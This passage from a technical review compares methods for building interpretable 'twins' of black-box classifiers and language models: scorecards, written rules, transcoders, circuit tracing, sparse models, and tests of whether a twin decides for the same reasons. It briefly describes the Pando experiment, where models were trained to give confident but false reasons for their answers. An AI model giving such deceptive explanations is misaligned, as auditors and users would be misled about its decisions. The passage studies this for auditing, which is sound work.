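where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the two rates. Ranking variables by this gap finds the best single variable, but the top 16 could largely repeat one another. For pairs, at least, this cost little. The two top-ranked variables matched the classifier on 81.1% of fresh texts, compared with 82.1% for the best pair from an exhaustive search.

One test message is "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The variable "amazing" is on because that word ranks high at "soooo", and it counts towards "positive". But "bad" and "worse" are also on, and their negative weights are larger, so the scorecard labels the message "negative", as the classifier does.

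Gao and colleagues compared the scorecards with a word-only baseline, which follows the same procedure but uses variables that record which words occur in the text. The table shows fidelity on new texts.

| Task | One variable | 16 variables | 16 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 95.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment of short messages | 69.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 83.3% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
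| Film reviews | 76.0% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 77.8% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Mean | 76.7% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

On average, a single internal variable gives higher fidelity than 16 words. The logical rules average 86.0%, so a rule with five conditions retains most of the fidelity. More variables help on the hard tasks. With 64, fidelity on sarcasm rises to 82.8%, though few people would want to read a scorecard that long.

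The result also holds for other classifiers. Across four of the tasks and six language models with up to about four billion parameters, scorecards with 16 variables had a fidelity of 77.3% to 95.3% and beat the word-only baseline by at least 11.5 percentage points. Other ways of reading the internal states matched the classifier slightly better. For example, omitting the correction in step 1 raised mean fidelity on the four tasks from 89.9% to 90.8%, but reduced the number of complete English words among the 64 selected names from 63 to 24. Readable names seem worth the loss of about one percentage point of fidelity.

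#### What the names mean

A variable's name identifies an event inside the classifier, and the name's everyday meaning is only a hint about what that event represents. When a variable is on, its name occurs in the text only 9.8% of the time. In one message, "hate" was on because of the words "dark" and "shameless". Ignoring every literal match barely changes fidelity (88.6%), which explains how J-Miner can beat the word-only baseline. But it also means that a person can't check whether "hate" should be on by looking for that word in the message.

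Gao and colleagues tested the hint by taking the variable that contributed most to each text's score, deleting the words where it appeared, and checking whether the classifier's own score moved in the direction the scorecard predicted. For toxicity, it did in 59.4% of cases, against 37.9% when they deleted the same number of random words. The average advantage over random deletion across all six tasks was 12.5 percentage points. The named variables do identify words that matter, but on film reviews the prediction was right only 51.5% of the time, so it isn't reliable for any one review.

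The classifiers got 281 of the test cases wrong. J-Miner's scorecards repeated 186 of these errors (66.2%), and the word-only baseline repeated 143 (50.9%), about as many as a coin toss would. When Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 variables but fitted their weights to the true labels, the scorecards still repeated 179 errors, and their overall fidelity was 88.7%. J-Miner's weights therefore contain very little that is specific to the classifier. Nearly all of the likeness comes from the variables, which the classifier computes for each new text.

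#### Running the rule without the classifier

To run the rule without the classifier, Gao and colleagues trained a small language model with 33 million parameters, which they call a text reader, to predict the 16 variables directly from the text. The scorecard stays fixed and takes its inputs from the reader.

The combination matched the classifier on 91.1% of texts, compared with 88.8% when the same scorecard used the classifier's real internal states. But the reader got all 16 variables right on only 18.4% of texts and was wrong about 3.7 of them on average. When its mistakes changed the score, they moved it towards the classifier's verdict 86% of the time. In the *Twilight* example, the reader switched "amazing" off and seven more negative variables on, which moved the score from −2.3 to −8.8. The verdict stayed the same, but the classifier's internal states don't support the reasons for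 it.

A second version of the reader also learned from the classifier's verdicts. Its fidelity rose to 93.3%, but it predicted the variables less accurately. A copy of the same small model trained only on the verdicts, with no variables or rule, reached 92.8%. The readable rule therefore doesn't reduce fidelity, but a reader can use the variables to convey the verdict even when it gets their values wrong. Someone who wants to explain the classifier should use its real internal states and treat the standalone version as a substitute that makes predictions with less compute.

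### Measurements of the text

Essays offer another source of variables, because teachers and linguists already know how to measure them. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, trained DeBERTa, a language model, to score school essays. For each of three essay questions from grades 6 and 8, with about 12,700 responses each, they trained one model to score Expression and one to score Conventions (grammar, mechanics and usage). They then described every essay by 61 features, such as average sentence length, vocabulary variety, and word overlap between neighbouring sentences, and fitted four kinds of twin to DeBERTa's scores.

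| Twin | Inputs | $R^2$ against DeBERTa | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Averages of six groups of features | .33–.57 | The essays used for fitting |
| Linear model | Averages of three to ten clusters of correlated features | .26–.55 | The essays used for fitting |
| Linear model | Up to eight statistical factors | .43–.86 | The essays used for fitting |
| Random forest | All 61 features | .81–.95 | Fresh essays |

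The forest did best for all six models, even though it faced the harder test. None of the linear models had the 61 features as separate inputs, so this result doesn't show that linear models can't imitate DeBERTa. Grouping the features loses information. The clustering method, for instance, treats two features as similar even if one rises when the other falls. If two such features are perfectly opposed, their average is always zero and gives the linear model no information. Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that the forest's lead could come from curved relationships, interactions or the information lost in grouping. Testing an ordinary linear model with all 61 inputs on the same fresh essays would show how much of the lead is due to grouping.

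#### Is a random forest transparent enough?

The missing comparison matters because a random forest is a poor candidate for a twin. This one has 100 trees, each up to ten tests deep. A tree of that depth can hold 1,023 tests, so the forest can hold more than 100,000, which is too many for anyone to read. Other researchers build twins to explain forests much like it.

Hemenway and Wolfe used SHAP to rank the forest's features by their average contribution to its scores, so the reader gets a summary of one black box that imitates another. The $R^2$ of .81 to .95 applies only to the forest, because a ranking alone can't predict any essay's score. To find out how closely the explanation matches the forest, they would have to rebuild the scores from the feature contributions, as Selbæk and Hammer did for other black boxes.

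The forest is still useful as a benchmark. It shows that the 61 features contain enough information to reproduce at least 81% of the variation in DeBERTa's scores. A builder could then fit a small tree or an additive model to the same features and compare its accuracy in reproducing those scores with the forest's. If the gap is small, the readable model can be the twin.

"Cohesion strength", which combines the overlap between sentences with the number of sentences, ranked first for all six models. That is plausible for Expression, where features that a researcher had linked to the scoring guide accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance of the 15 leading features. For Conventions the figure was only 12% to 18%, so DeBERTa may be rewarding long, well-connected essays when it should be marking grammar. But a twin can attribute a score only to features that someone has measured, and the grammar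 features were crude (one covered only certain errors in subject-verb agreement). The forest may have relied on cohesion because it had no good measure of grammar.

### A rule written in plain words

A language model can also write the twin. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this on black boxes whose true rules they knew. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter language model, each to follow a hidden decision tree. Each input describes a car, a film or a request to an AI system in ten named fields, and the tree uses one to four of them. GPT-5.1 is given ten cases with the black box's answers and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to the other 90 cases to measure the rule's fidelity.

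With only the ten cases to go on, fidelity depended heavily on how many fields the hidden tree used:

| Fields in the hidden tree | Fidelity of the written rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 83.9% |
| 3 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 57.2% |

With four fields, the rule is barely better than always giving the more common answer. The cause is probably the small number of cases rather than the language model. A tree with four fields has 16 leaves, and ten random cases can't cover them all. Even a program that searched directly for decision trees consistent with the ten cases reached only 58.2%.

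The black boxes can also give reasons for their answers. Zhong and colleagues trained a third of them to add a true reason to each answer and a third to add a confident but false one, based on fields that played no part in the decision. The rest were not trained to give reasons. The table shows average fidelity when the rule writer received extra information about the ten cases.

| Information given to the rule writer | No training in reasons | Honest reasons | False reasons |
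|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Cases and the black box's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Cases and the influence of each field on the output | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Honest reasons help most, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether its reasons are honest. Estimates of each field's influence, computed from the network's internals, help about the same amount whatever reasons the black box has learned to give. Zhong and colleagues computed these estimates with a method called relevance patching.

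Written rules are easy to read and to test on new cases. In *Pando*, however, every input comes with ten named fields that the rules can use. For raw text such as ordinary emails or reviews, the rule writer would also have to invent the fields, and a rule such as "reject if the tone is hostile" depends on which texts the model applying it classifies as hostile.

### Tying rules to neurons

None of these rules identifies the parts of the network that produce an answer. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) tries to link rules to those parts, partly using arithmetic problems. A language model first proposes conditions, such as "the first number is divisible by 3", and an algorithm combines them into rules that separate the problems the network gets right from those it gets wrong. The researchers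 then replace the outputs of whole groups of neurons with typical values. If answers change, they split the group and repeat the test until they find the individual neurons responsible. Finally, for each of these neurons, they fit a rule that predicts which problems' answers will change when they replace its output.

Disabling all the neurons found in this way turned at least 97.6% of correct arithmetic answers into wrong ones. That alone is weak evidence, since damaging a network in many places can easily ruin its arithmetic. The same change also corrected up to 72.8% of the originally wrong answers, which is more surprising. These rules describe when a neuron matters but don't give the answer to a problem, so they can supplement a twin but not replace it.

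### Replacing part of the network

Two larger projects pair a language model with a more readable network. Both explain next-token prediction rather than classification. They also need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Outsiders sometimes study an open model in place of a closed one, but *Surrogate Fidelity* finds that the two models' answers match more closely than the reasons behind them.

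A language model's layers contain two kinds of component. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small neural network called an MLP then processes the information at each position. Single neurons in the MLPs are hard to interpret because many respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, worked at the AI company Anthropic on a replacement for the MLPs. They trained a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output at layer $\ell$ is

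$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activity of the features at layer $\ell'$ and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the weights of their contributions to layer $\ell$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times \text{(penalty for active features)}$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output. This is the familiar trade between match and simplicity, with the number of active features as the measure of simplicity. The largest version for a small 18-layer model had ten million features, about 88 of them active per token. People interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

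The replacement model uses the features in place of the MLPs. Its most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. That is low compared with J-Miner's fidelity, but chance agreement is close to zero because there are thousands of possible tokens. Ameisen and colleagues also excluded easy tokens by testing only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. However, errors in one layer feed into the next, so the replacement can drift far from the original by the final layer.

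Other tests can give very different figures. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time on a narrow set of prompts about AI agents' memory. The two figures are hard to compare because the models, replacements and texts all differ.

#### Tracing a single prompt

A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain every prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it for each prompt they study. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information flows from each position to every other. They hold these patterns fixed, along with the scaling factors that keep the numbers in range. They also add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the MLP's real output minus the output the features produce. If these are 5.0 and 4.4, the error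 term is 0.6.

The adjusted model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to the error terms, which absorb everything the features fail to capture. The match is therefore guaranteed and is not evidence of a good explanation. Researchers adjust the model to make its arithmetic traceable. With attention and scaling fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. A feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.8 adds 1.6 to the next feature's input, and researchers can draw all such contributions as a graph.

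In one example, the prompt introduces the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and opens a bracket with the letter N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed into features that promote the word's first letter, and these feed into a feature that promotes "DAG".

Researchers judge a graph by its replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that comes from the words of the prompt rather than from error terms. For one prompt the score was 0.61, compared with 0.37 when each feature could contribute to only one layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for building these models, reports scores of about 0.8 for two small open models. Training the features for the one-billion-parameter model took 17 hours on eight specialised chips, so a university group could now use the method.

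#### What the graphs leave out

Fixing the attention patterns removes part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but it omits the interesting step, which is that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this limitation made their graphs essentially useless. On garbled text, nearly everything in the graph can be an error term.

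The graphs are also large, often with hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections even after the researchers remove the least important parts. The researchers simplify them further by grouping related features by hand. A graph is therefore much harder to read than a decision tree with 15 tests, and it covers one prediction instead of the whole model.

*Pando* tested whether such graphs help predict a black box's behaviour. On black boxes not trained to give reasons, the rule writer reached 75.0% with the ten cases alone and 73.3% when it was also given graphs, a difference within the margin of error. These graphs used an existing set of features for an open model, and a person might get more out of them than a language model did. But the features for cars and films were simple and the hidden rules were short, so one would have hoped for some benefit.

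A later paper, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), raises doubts about the features themselves. It argues for judging by how well the whole replacement model predicts text, rather than by how well the features reconstruct each MLP's output. According to its title, many of the features are "neurons in disguise". Ameisen and colleagues had found that their features beat the original neurons on every measure, even after they set weakly active neurons to zero. If the newer paper is right, some of the work of training separate features may be unnecessary.

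A replacement model can also go out of date. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact stored in a language model and kept the old replacement. The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact but hardly changed on prompts about related facts. Training the features further on general text didn't fix this. Developers who update a model therefore have to check its replacement on the specific behaviour they changed. Even an up-to-date replacement with a good score may reach the original's answer by a different mechanism.

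### A sparse model linked by bridges

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models to be easier to read from the outset. They forced nearly all of the weights connecting neurons to be zero, because a neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

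The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict code equally well. One model needed nine connections to close a quotation with the right mark. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention component copies this information to the end of the text.

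Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Correctly predicting a new mistake is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a high match on ordinary inputs would be.

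A sparse model on its own is a transparent model, or at least a more transparent one. To make it a twin, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained it together with bridges to an existing dense model. There is a bridge before every attention component and every MLP. It consists of an encoder, which translates the dense model's internal numbers into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. Training has three aims besides ordinary text prediction:

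- The encoder should predict the sparse model's numbers from the dense model's.
- The decoder should do the reverse.
- A run that starts in one model and crosses a bridge into the other should end with the dense model's prediction.

The last aim ties the two models together step by step, so it asks for more than the same final answer.

The researchers tested the link by making a change in the sparse model and carrying it over to the dense one. In a text with a double quotation mark, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single" and translated the change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed the signal that distinguishes a line such as "return True" from one such as "while True", which must end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.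 The researchers picked both changes by hand, used models with four layers, and call the results preliminary.

Sparsity makes circuits easier to read, but at a given size, sparser models predict text less well. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability. Using a larger network with the same number of non-zero weights improves both ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones.

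Since then, researchers have made more progress on interpreting these models than on enlarging them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automatic method that found readable descriptions for up to 20% to 30% of the non-zero weights that matter most to a sparse model's predictions, compared with at most 3% in dense models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists the size limit of tens of millions of weights and the cost of training as open problems.

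Gao, Rajaram and colleagues suggest reducing the computation needed by linking a sparse model to a large dense one on a single important kind of text, such as requests that the model should refuse. Deciding whether to refuse or comply is close to classification, so this would make the method more like the twins that other researchers build for classifiers.

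## Testing whether the twin decides for the same reasons

A twin can match the black box's output on every case in the data and still give the wrong explanation for it. This happens most easily when two features always vary together, because no case in the data can then show which of the two a model uses.

### Two features that always move together

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loan applicants. 300 have missed a payment and have a low credit score, and the other 700 have neither problem. The black box refuses everyone who has missed a payment, regardless of score, while the twin refuses everyone with a low score, regardless of missed payments. They agree on all 1,000 applicants, so fidelity is 100% and kappa is 1. The twin also repeats all of the black box's errors, so measuring fidelity on errors doesn't reveal the difference either.

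Two other rules would match the black box's answers just as well. One refuses only people with both problems, and the other refuses people with either. The four rules give different answers only for people who have one problem but not the other.

| Rule | Both problems | Neither | Missed payment only | Low score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment (the black box) | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |
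| Low score (the twin) | refuse | approve | approve | refuse |
| Both required | refuse | approve | approve | approve |
| Either is enough | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse |

An evaluator who can query the black box can tell these rules apart with just two invented applicants, one for each of the last two columns. An evaluator who can't query it has to wait for real applicants like these. If they make up 4% of next year's applicants, the twin will have a fidelity of 96% despite being wrong about every applicant who could have tested it.

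If the features always move together, the mistake doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the black box's answers. But people also use explanations as advice. A refused applicant who trusts the twin will try to raise her credit score, and the black box will refuse her again because of the missed payment. Features that move together may also stop doing so, for example if the formula for the credit score changes.

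The twin can even get the direction of an effect wrong. If features $a$ and $b$ are always equal, the scores $a$, $2a-b$ and $2b-a$ are the same on every case, but the weight of $a$ is 1, 2 or −1. *Can we Agree?* (2023) describes how models can make similar predictions for an input while giving its features different importance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models of nearly identical accuracy gave the same feature opposite signs, with no diagnostic to predict when this would happen. Rudin's objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS raises the same problem, and the comparison of methods for simplifying random forests also found that different variables could produce similar predictions.

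### Removing one sentence at a time

Some people study an open language model because they can't inspect a closed one. For this situation, *Surrogate Fidelity* measures how well the two models agree on answers and, separately, on reasons. The open models are stand-ins rather than twins in the usual sense, since nobody fitted them to the closed models and they are hard to interpret themselves. But anyone who uses one to explain a closed model has to assume, as with a twin, that both models respond to the same things.

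The researchers, at Meta, compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The closed ones included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old. The study left out the GPT-5 and Claude families because they don't give users the probabilities that the method needs. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 short passages, each with a question to answer "true" or "false". A model's score for a prompt $x$ is

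$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$$

The researchers then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt, including the instructions and the question, and recorded how much the score fell:

$$a_i(x) = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

If the score is 3.0 for the full prompt and 0.5 without one sentence, that sentence contributes 2.5 towards "true". Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' scores. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their $a_i$ values over all 27,516 removals.

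Across the 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was .718 and the median attribution fidelity was .451. For pairs of an open and a closed model, the medians were .669 and .404. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity dropped to .168. On other tests of reading and reasoning, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons.

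Random noise explains very little of the shortfall. When the researchers ran each model five times, agreement between the repeats was high enough for attribution fidelity to reach at least .913 for every pair. To find a lower limit, they shuffled one model's values among sentences with the same role and position in the prompt, from prompts with the same true answer and the same answers from both models. The two models' values still agreed at .175 after the shuffle, regardless of what the sentences said. Most of this agreement came from the effect of removing the question. For passage sentences alone, attribution fidelity was .404 and the shuffled value was only .017, so the models share a good deal of their response to the text.

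#### Holding the true answer fixed

Comparing .718 with .451 exaggerates the difference between how well the twin matches the classifier's answers and how well it matches its reasons. Suppose two models both give an average score of +5 to questions whose true answer is "true" and −5 to those whose true answer is "false". Within each group, each model's scores have a variance of 5 and are uncorrelated with the other model's. If the groups are the same size, the correlation over all questions is 25/30, which gives a prediction fidelity of .69. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two group averages.

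Attribution fidelity mostly avoids this effect because subtracting two scores for the same question cancels the average they share. The researchers therefore recalculated both measures on questions with the same true answer, then on those that both models got right.

| Questions | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 |
| True answer is "true" | .498 | .428 |
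| True answer is "false" | .407 | .429 |
| "True", both models right | .214 | .559 |
| "False", both models right | .197 | .508 |

Holding the answer fixed nearly closes the gap for "true" and slightly reverses it for "false". The larger reversal in the last two rows is harder to interpret, because selecting questions that both models got right also narrows the range of scores, which lowers correlations. Still, the table shows that much of the .718 came from both models' ability to answer correctly. This doesn't raise the attribution fidelity, which remains far below .913, the highest value possible given the noise.

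Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a stand-in, because pairs of models that scored high on it usually scored high on the other measure too, with a rank correlation of .94.

#### Attention patterns

Similar attention patterns do not show that two models reach their answers in the same way. The researchers compared the attention patterns of the five open models they ran themselves and found them very similar, with a median squared correlation of .904. But one model's attention to a sentence explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how removing that sentence changed another model's score.

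This is partly because attention is never negative, whereas a sentence can count for or against an answer. Attention did better at predicting the size of the effect regardless of direction, explaining 20% of the variation over all sentences and 12% to 14% within passages. Similar attention therefore shows that two models take information from the same places, but it is weak evidence that they use it in the same way.

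#### When a stand-in is more reliable

Average agreement between the models hides large differences between questions. In a case study, the researchers used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o. They ranked questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single passage sentence. Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's for 82% of the questions in the top third and 47% of the rest. Chance would give 29% in the top third, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question gave 63%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help find the questions where the two models agreed.

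The result mostly concerns questions that Qwen answers "true", since one sentence often states a true fact outright, while a "false" answer may depend on something the passage leaves out. Qwen was also a poor stand-in for explaining mistakes it didn't share. Across six models that the researchers reached only through an online interface, Qwen identified the most influential sentence in 66% to 80% of top-third cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, but in 40% to 49% where Qwen was right and the other model was wrong. Someone investigating an error should therefore first check that the stand-in makes the same error.

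### How a reward for simplicity can favour the wrong mechanism

Removing sentences or changing features shows which inputs an answer depends on, but two models can depend on the same inputs and still process them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives the example of sorting algorithms that produce the same sorted list by different steps. The paper focuses on transcoders, the sets of features that take the place of a language model's MLPs in a replacement model.

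In his toy model, the original network turns each number in a list into its absolute value. It uses two units per number, one for positive values and one for negative values:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

where $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. A transcoder trained on random lists finds these units. Olah then made one particular list recur in the training data, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. A faithful account of this list needs three active features, one for each 1. A single feature that recognises the whole list and outputs the whole answer does the same job, and the penalty for active features makes it cheaper. The transcoder learned such a feature when the list made up only 5% of the data, although nothing in the original network treats that list as special.

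Suppose a simplified version of the feature computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), the twin gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first number drops to 0.5 and no other feature responds, the twin gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while the original gives (0.5, 1, 1). An explanation based on this feature would imply that the second output depends on the first input, which is false of the original.

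Olah found that the false feature forms only when both the repetition and the penalty are present, and that their product determines how strongly it forms. As a partial remedy, he added a second penalty for differences in how the two models' outputs respond to small changes in each input. This removed the false feature from the toy model but left some other features slightly distorted. He thinks real language models shouldn't match perfectly on this measure, because their neurons take part in several computations at once, and he asks readers to treat the whole note as preliminary.

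Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of several layers, can also take a shortcut. Suppose a network's first layer computes from income and debt that an applicant is overstretched, and its second layer turns that into a refusal. A faithful replacement needs an active feature at each layer. But a first-layer feature that is already active can produce both outputs, so the second-layer feature can stay off. The extra output adds relatively little to the penalty if the penalty depends on the overall length of a feature's output weights, because four equal outputs then incur only twice the penalty of one. The resulting graph runs from income and debt straight to the refusal and omits the middle step. An evaluator could expose this by blocking the "overstretched" signal in the original network. The refusal would disappear, though the graph implies that it would remain.

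#### Tests against known units

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of real language models, so it is difficult to say how often this happens in them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, therefore trained a small language model on children's stories whose units are known by design. Each MLP in the model has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight can be active at a time, so its output is exactly the sum of those neurons' contributions. They then trained a transcoder on one of the layers, with the same number of features and the same limit on how many can be active, and compared its features with the real neurons.

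The transcoder's error was only 1% of the variation in the layer's output. But the average similarity between a neuron's contribution and that of the closest learned feature was 0.709 (an angle of about 45 degrees), on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This average can combine neurons that the transcoder recovered well with rarely active ones that it missed with little effect on its error, so not every feature is necessarily wrong. Still, a transcoder of exactly the right size can match a layer's outputs almost perfectly while recovering only part of the mechanism.

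The error on a layer's output is also an unreliable guide to how the whole model behaves. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only some of the MLPs' original neurons and passed their output through a trained linear correction. With this replacement, the model's text predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, even though the replacement reproduced the MLPs' outputs considerably less well. Some of the structure that transcoders capture therefore doesn't affect what the model does.

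Two replacements for the same model can also support different conclusions. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested the well-known finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. The original researchers could redirect the rhyme only by changing features at the line break before that line. Jacopin tried similar changes on four much smaller open models, using several cross-layer transcoders. These changes worked only at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word.

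The size of the effect depended heavily on the transcoder. For the same small model and rhyme, the best setting with one transcoder multiplied the target word's probability by almost 34,000, while the best with another multiplied it by 5.4. In one case, swapping a single feature changed the factor from 3.5 to 33,860. Jacopin concludes that the magnitude is a property of the transcoder, not the model.

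He also ran a test without a transcoder, replacing the model's whole internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that rhymes differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with four without the replacement. This result doesn't depend on a choice of features, and it fits his conclusion that, with these models and transcoders, only changes made next to the rhyming word have an effect. He found no plan at the line break in any of his tests, but he doesn't claim that there is none, and he doesn't think the result refutes the finding about Haiku, a far larger model.

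### Several twins that match equally well

The four lending rules show that twins with the same fidelity can give different reasons. To investigate whether this is a problem for a particular twin, the builder can fit it again.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, trained one random forest on each of two medical data sets and kept each forest fixed. They generated 1,000 artificial cases, labelled them with the forest's answers, fitted a small decision tree as the twin, and repeated this 100 times with new cases. They counted two trees as the same if they tested the same features in the same positions, even if the thresholds differed. They then repeated the experiment with a procedure that keeps adding cases, up to 100,000, until the choice of twin is unlikely to change.

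| Data and twin | Most common structure, 1,000 cases | Most common structure, more cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography, tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammography, rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Mammography, formula | 66% | 83% |
| Breast cancer, tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast cancer, rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Breast cancer, formula | 48% | 95% |

With 1,000 cases, two people who each received a single tree for the breast cancer forest had at most an 11% chance of getting the same one. The most common twin was also not necessarily the best. The mammography rule list that came up most often with 1,000 cases appeared only once in 100 runs with the larger samples. The list that came up most often with those samples checked for an irregularly shaped growth as its first step instead of its second.

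The number of cases needed depends on how close the competition is. Let $d$ be the difference in average mismatch between the best twin and a rival, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from case to case. For a 5% risk that a new sample would favour the rival, the requirement is

$$n > \frac{2 \times 1.645^2 \, \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

Suppose one tree's fidelity is a percentage point higher than another's, and on 10% of cases one tree matches the black box and the other doesn't. Then $d$ is 0.01, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.10, and the builder needs about 5,400 cases. If the gap is half a point, the builder needs four times as many.

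#### Stable twins with the wrong reason

A twin can come out the same on every refit and still give the wrong reason for a decision. In the bank's data, missed payments and low credit scores separate the applicants equally well, so a tree algorithm has to break the tie. If it always takes the first column in the table and that column is the credit score, all 100 refits will give the same false reason.

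Some measures of stability can't detect this even when the refits differ. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) calls a method stable if it divides the cases the same way after refitting on slightly different data. It scores two trees with the Rand index, the share of pairs of cases for which the trees agree on whether the two cases share a leaf. It assumes that trees with identical divisions have the same interpretation. But a tree that tests for missed payments and one that tests for low scores divide the 1,000 applicants identically, so their Rand index on those applicants is a perfect 1.

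The builder should therefore vary more than the sample when refitting the twin. One useful test is to refit it without the feature it relies on most. If fidelity hardly falls, another feature can take its place, and the data don't show which one the black box uses. Shuffling the order of the columns exposes arbitrary tie-breaks, and fitting a different kind of twin shows whether the reason depends on the form of the model. If two twins match the black box equally well, the builder can look for realistic inputs on which they disagree and run the black box on those. In the bank's case, this search finds the two applicants who settle the question.

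Whether this testing is necessary depends on what the twin is for. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) point out that a tree that replaces the black box correctly explains the decisions it makes, even if its structure is partly due to chance. If the black box keeps making the decisions, people need an explanation that others could reproduce. They warn that many published trees may reflect the generated data more than the model they are meant to explain.

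Retraining the black box can also change the explanations. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that two models with similar accuracy may have different explanations for the same prediction. A bank that retrains its classifier on the same records may need to give an applicant a new reason for the same refusal, and a faithful twin should reflect that change. Generating more artificial cases won't remove this variation, because it comes from the black box.

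*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) shows that someone can mislead people by choosing a twin that looks fairer than its black box and still has high fidelity.

### What to ask for when judging a twin

The most informative results to request are those on changed inputs. For each explanation in a sample, the evaluator changes the feature given as the reason until the twin's answer changes, then checks whether the black box's answer changes too. In the bank's case, raising the credit score would change the twin's answer for all 300 refused applicants and the black box's answer for none. The evaluator should also change features that the twin ignores. If the black box's answer then changes, the twin is missing a reason. If 300 randomly chosen changes produce no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement on changes of that kind is probably below 1%.

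The changed cases must describe applicants who could exist, because failing to predict how the black box treats impossible applicants doesn't make a twin misleading. Some tests should change two features together, because changing one at a time misses reasons that involve both. For example, if either a missed payment or a low score is enough for refusal, an applicant with both will still be refused after the evaluator removes only one.

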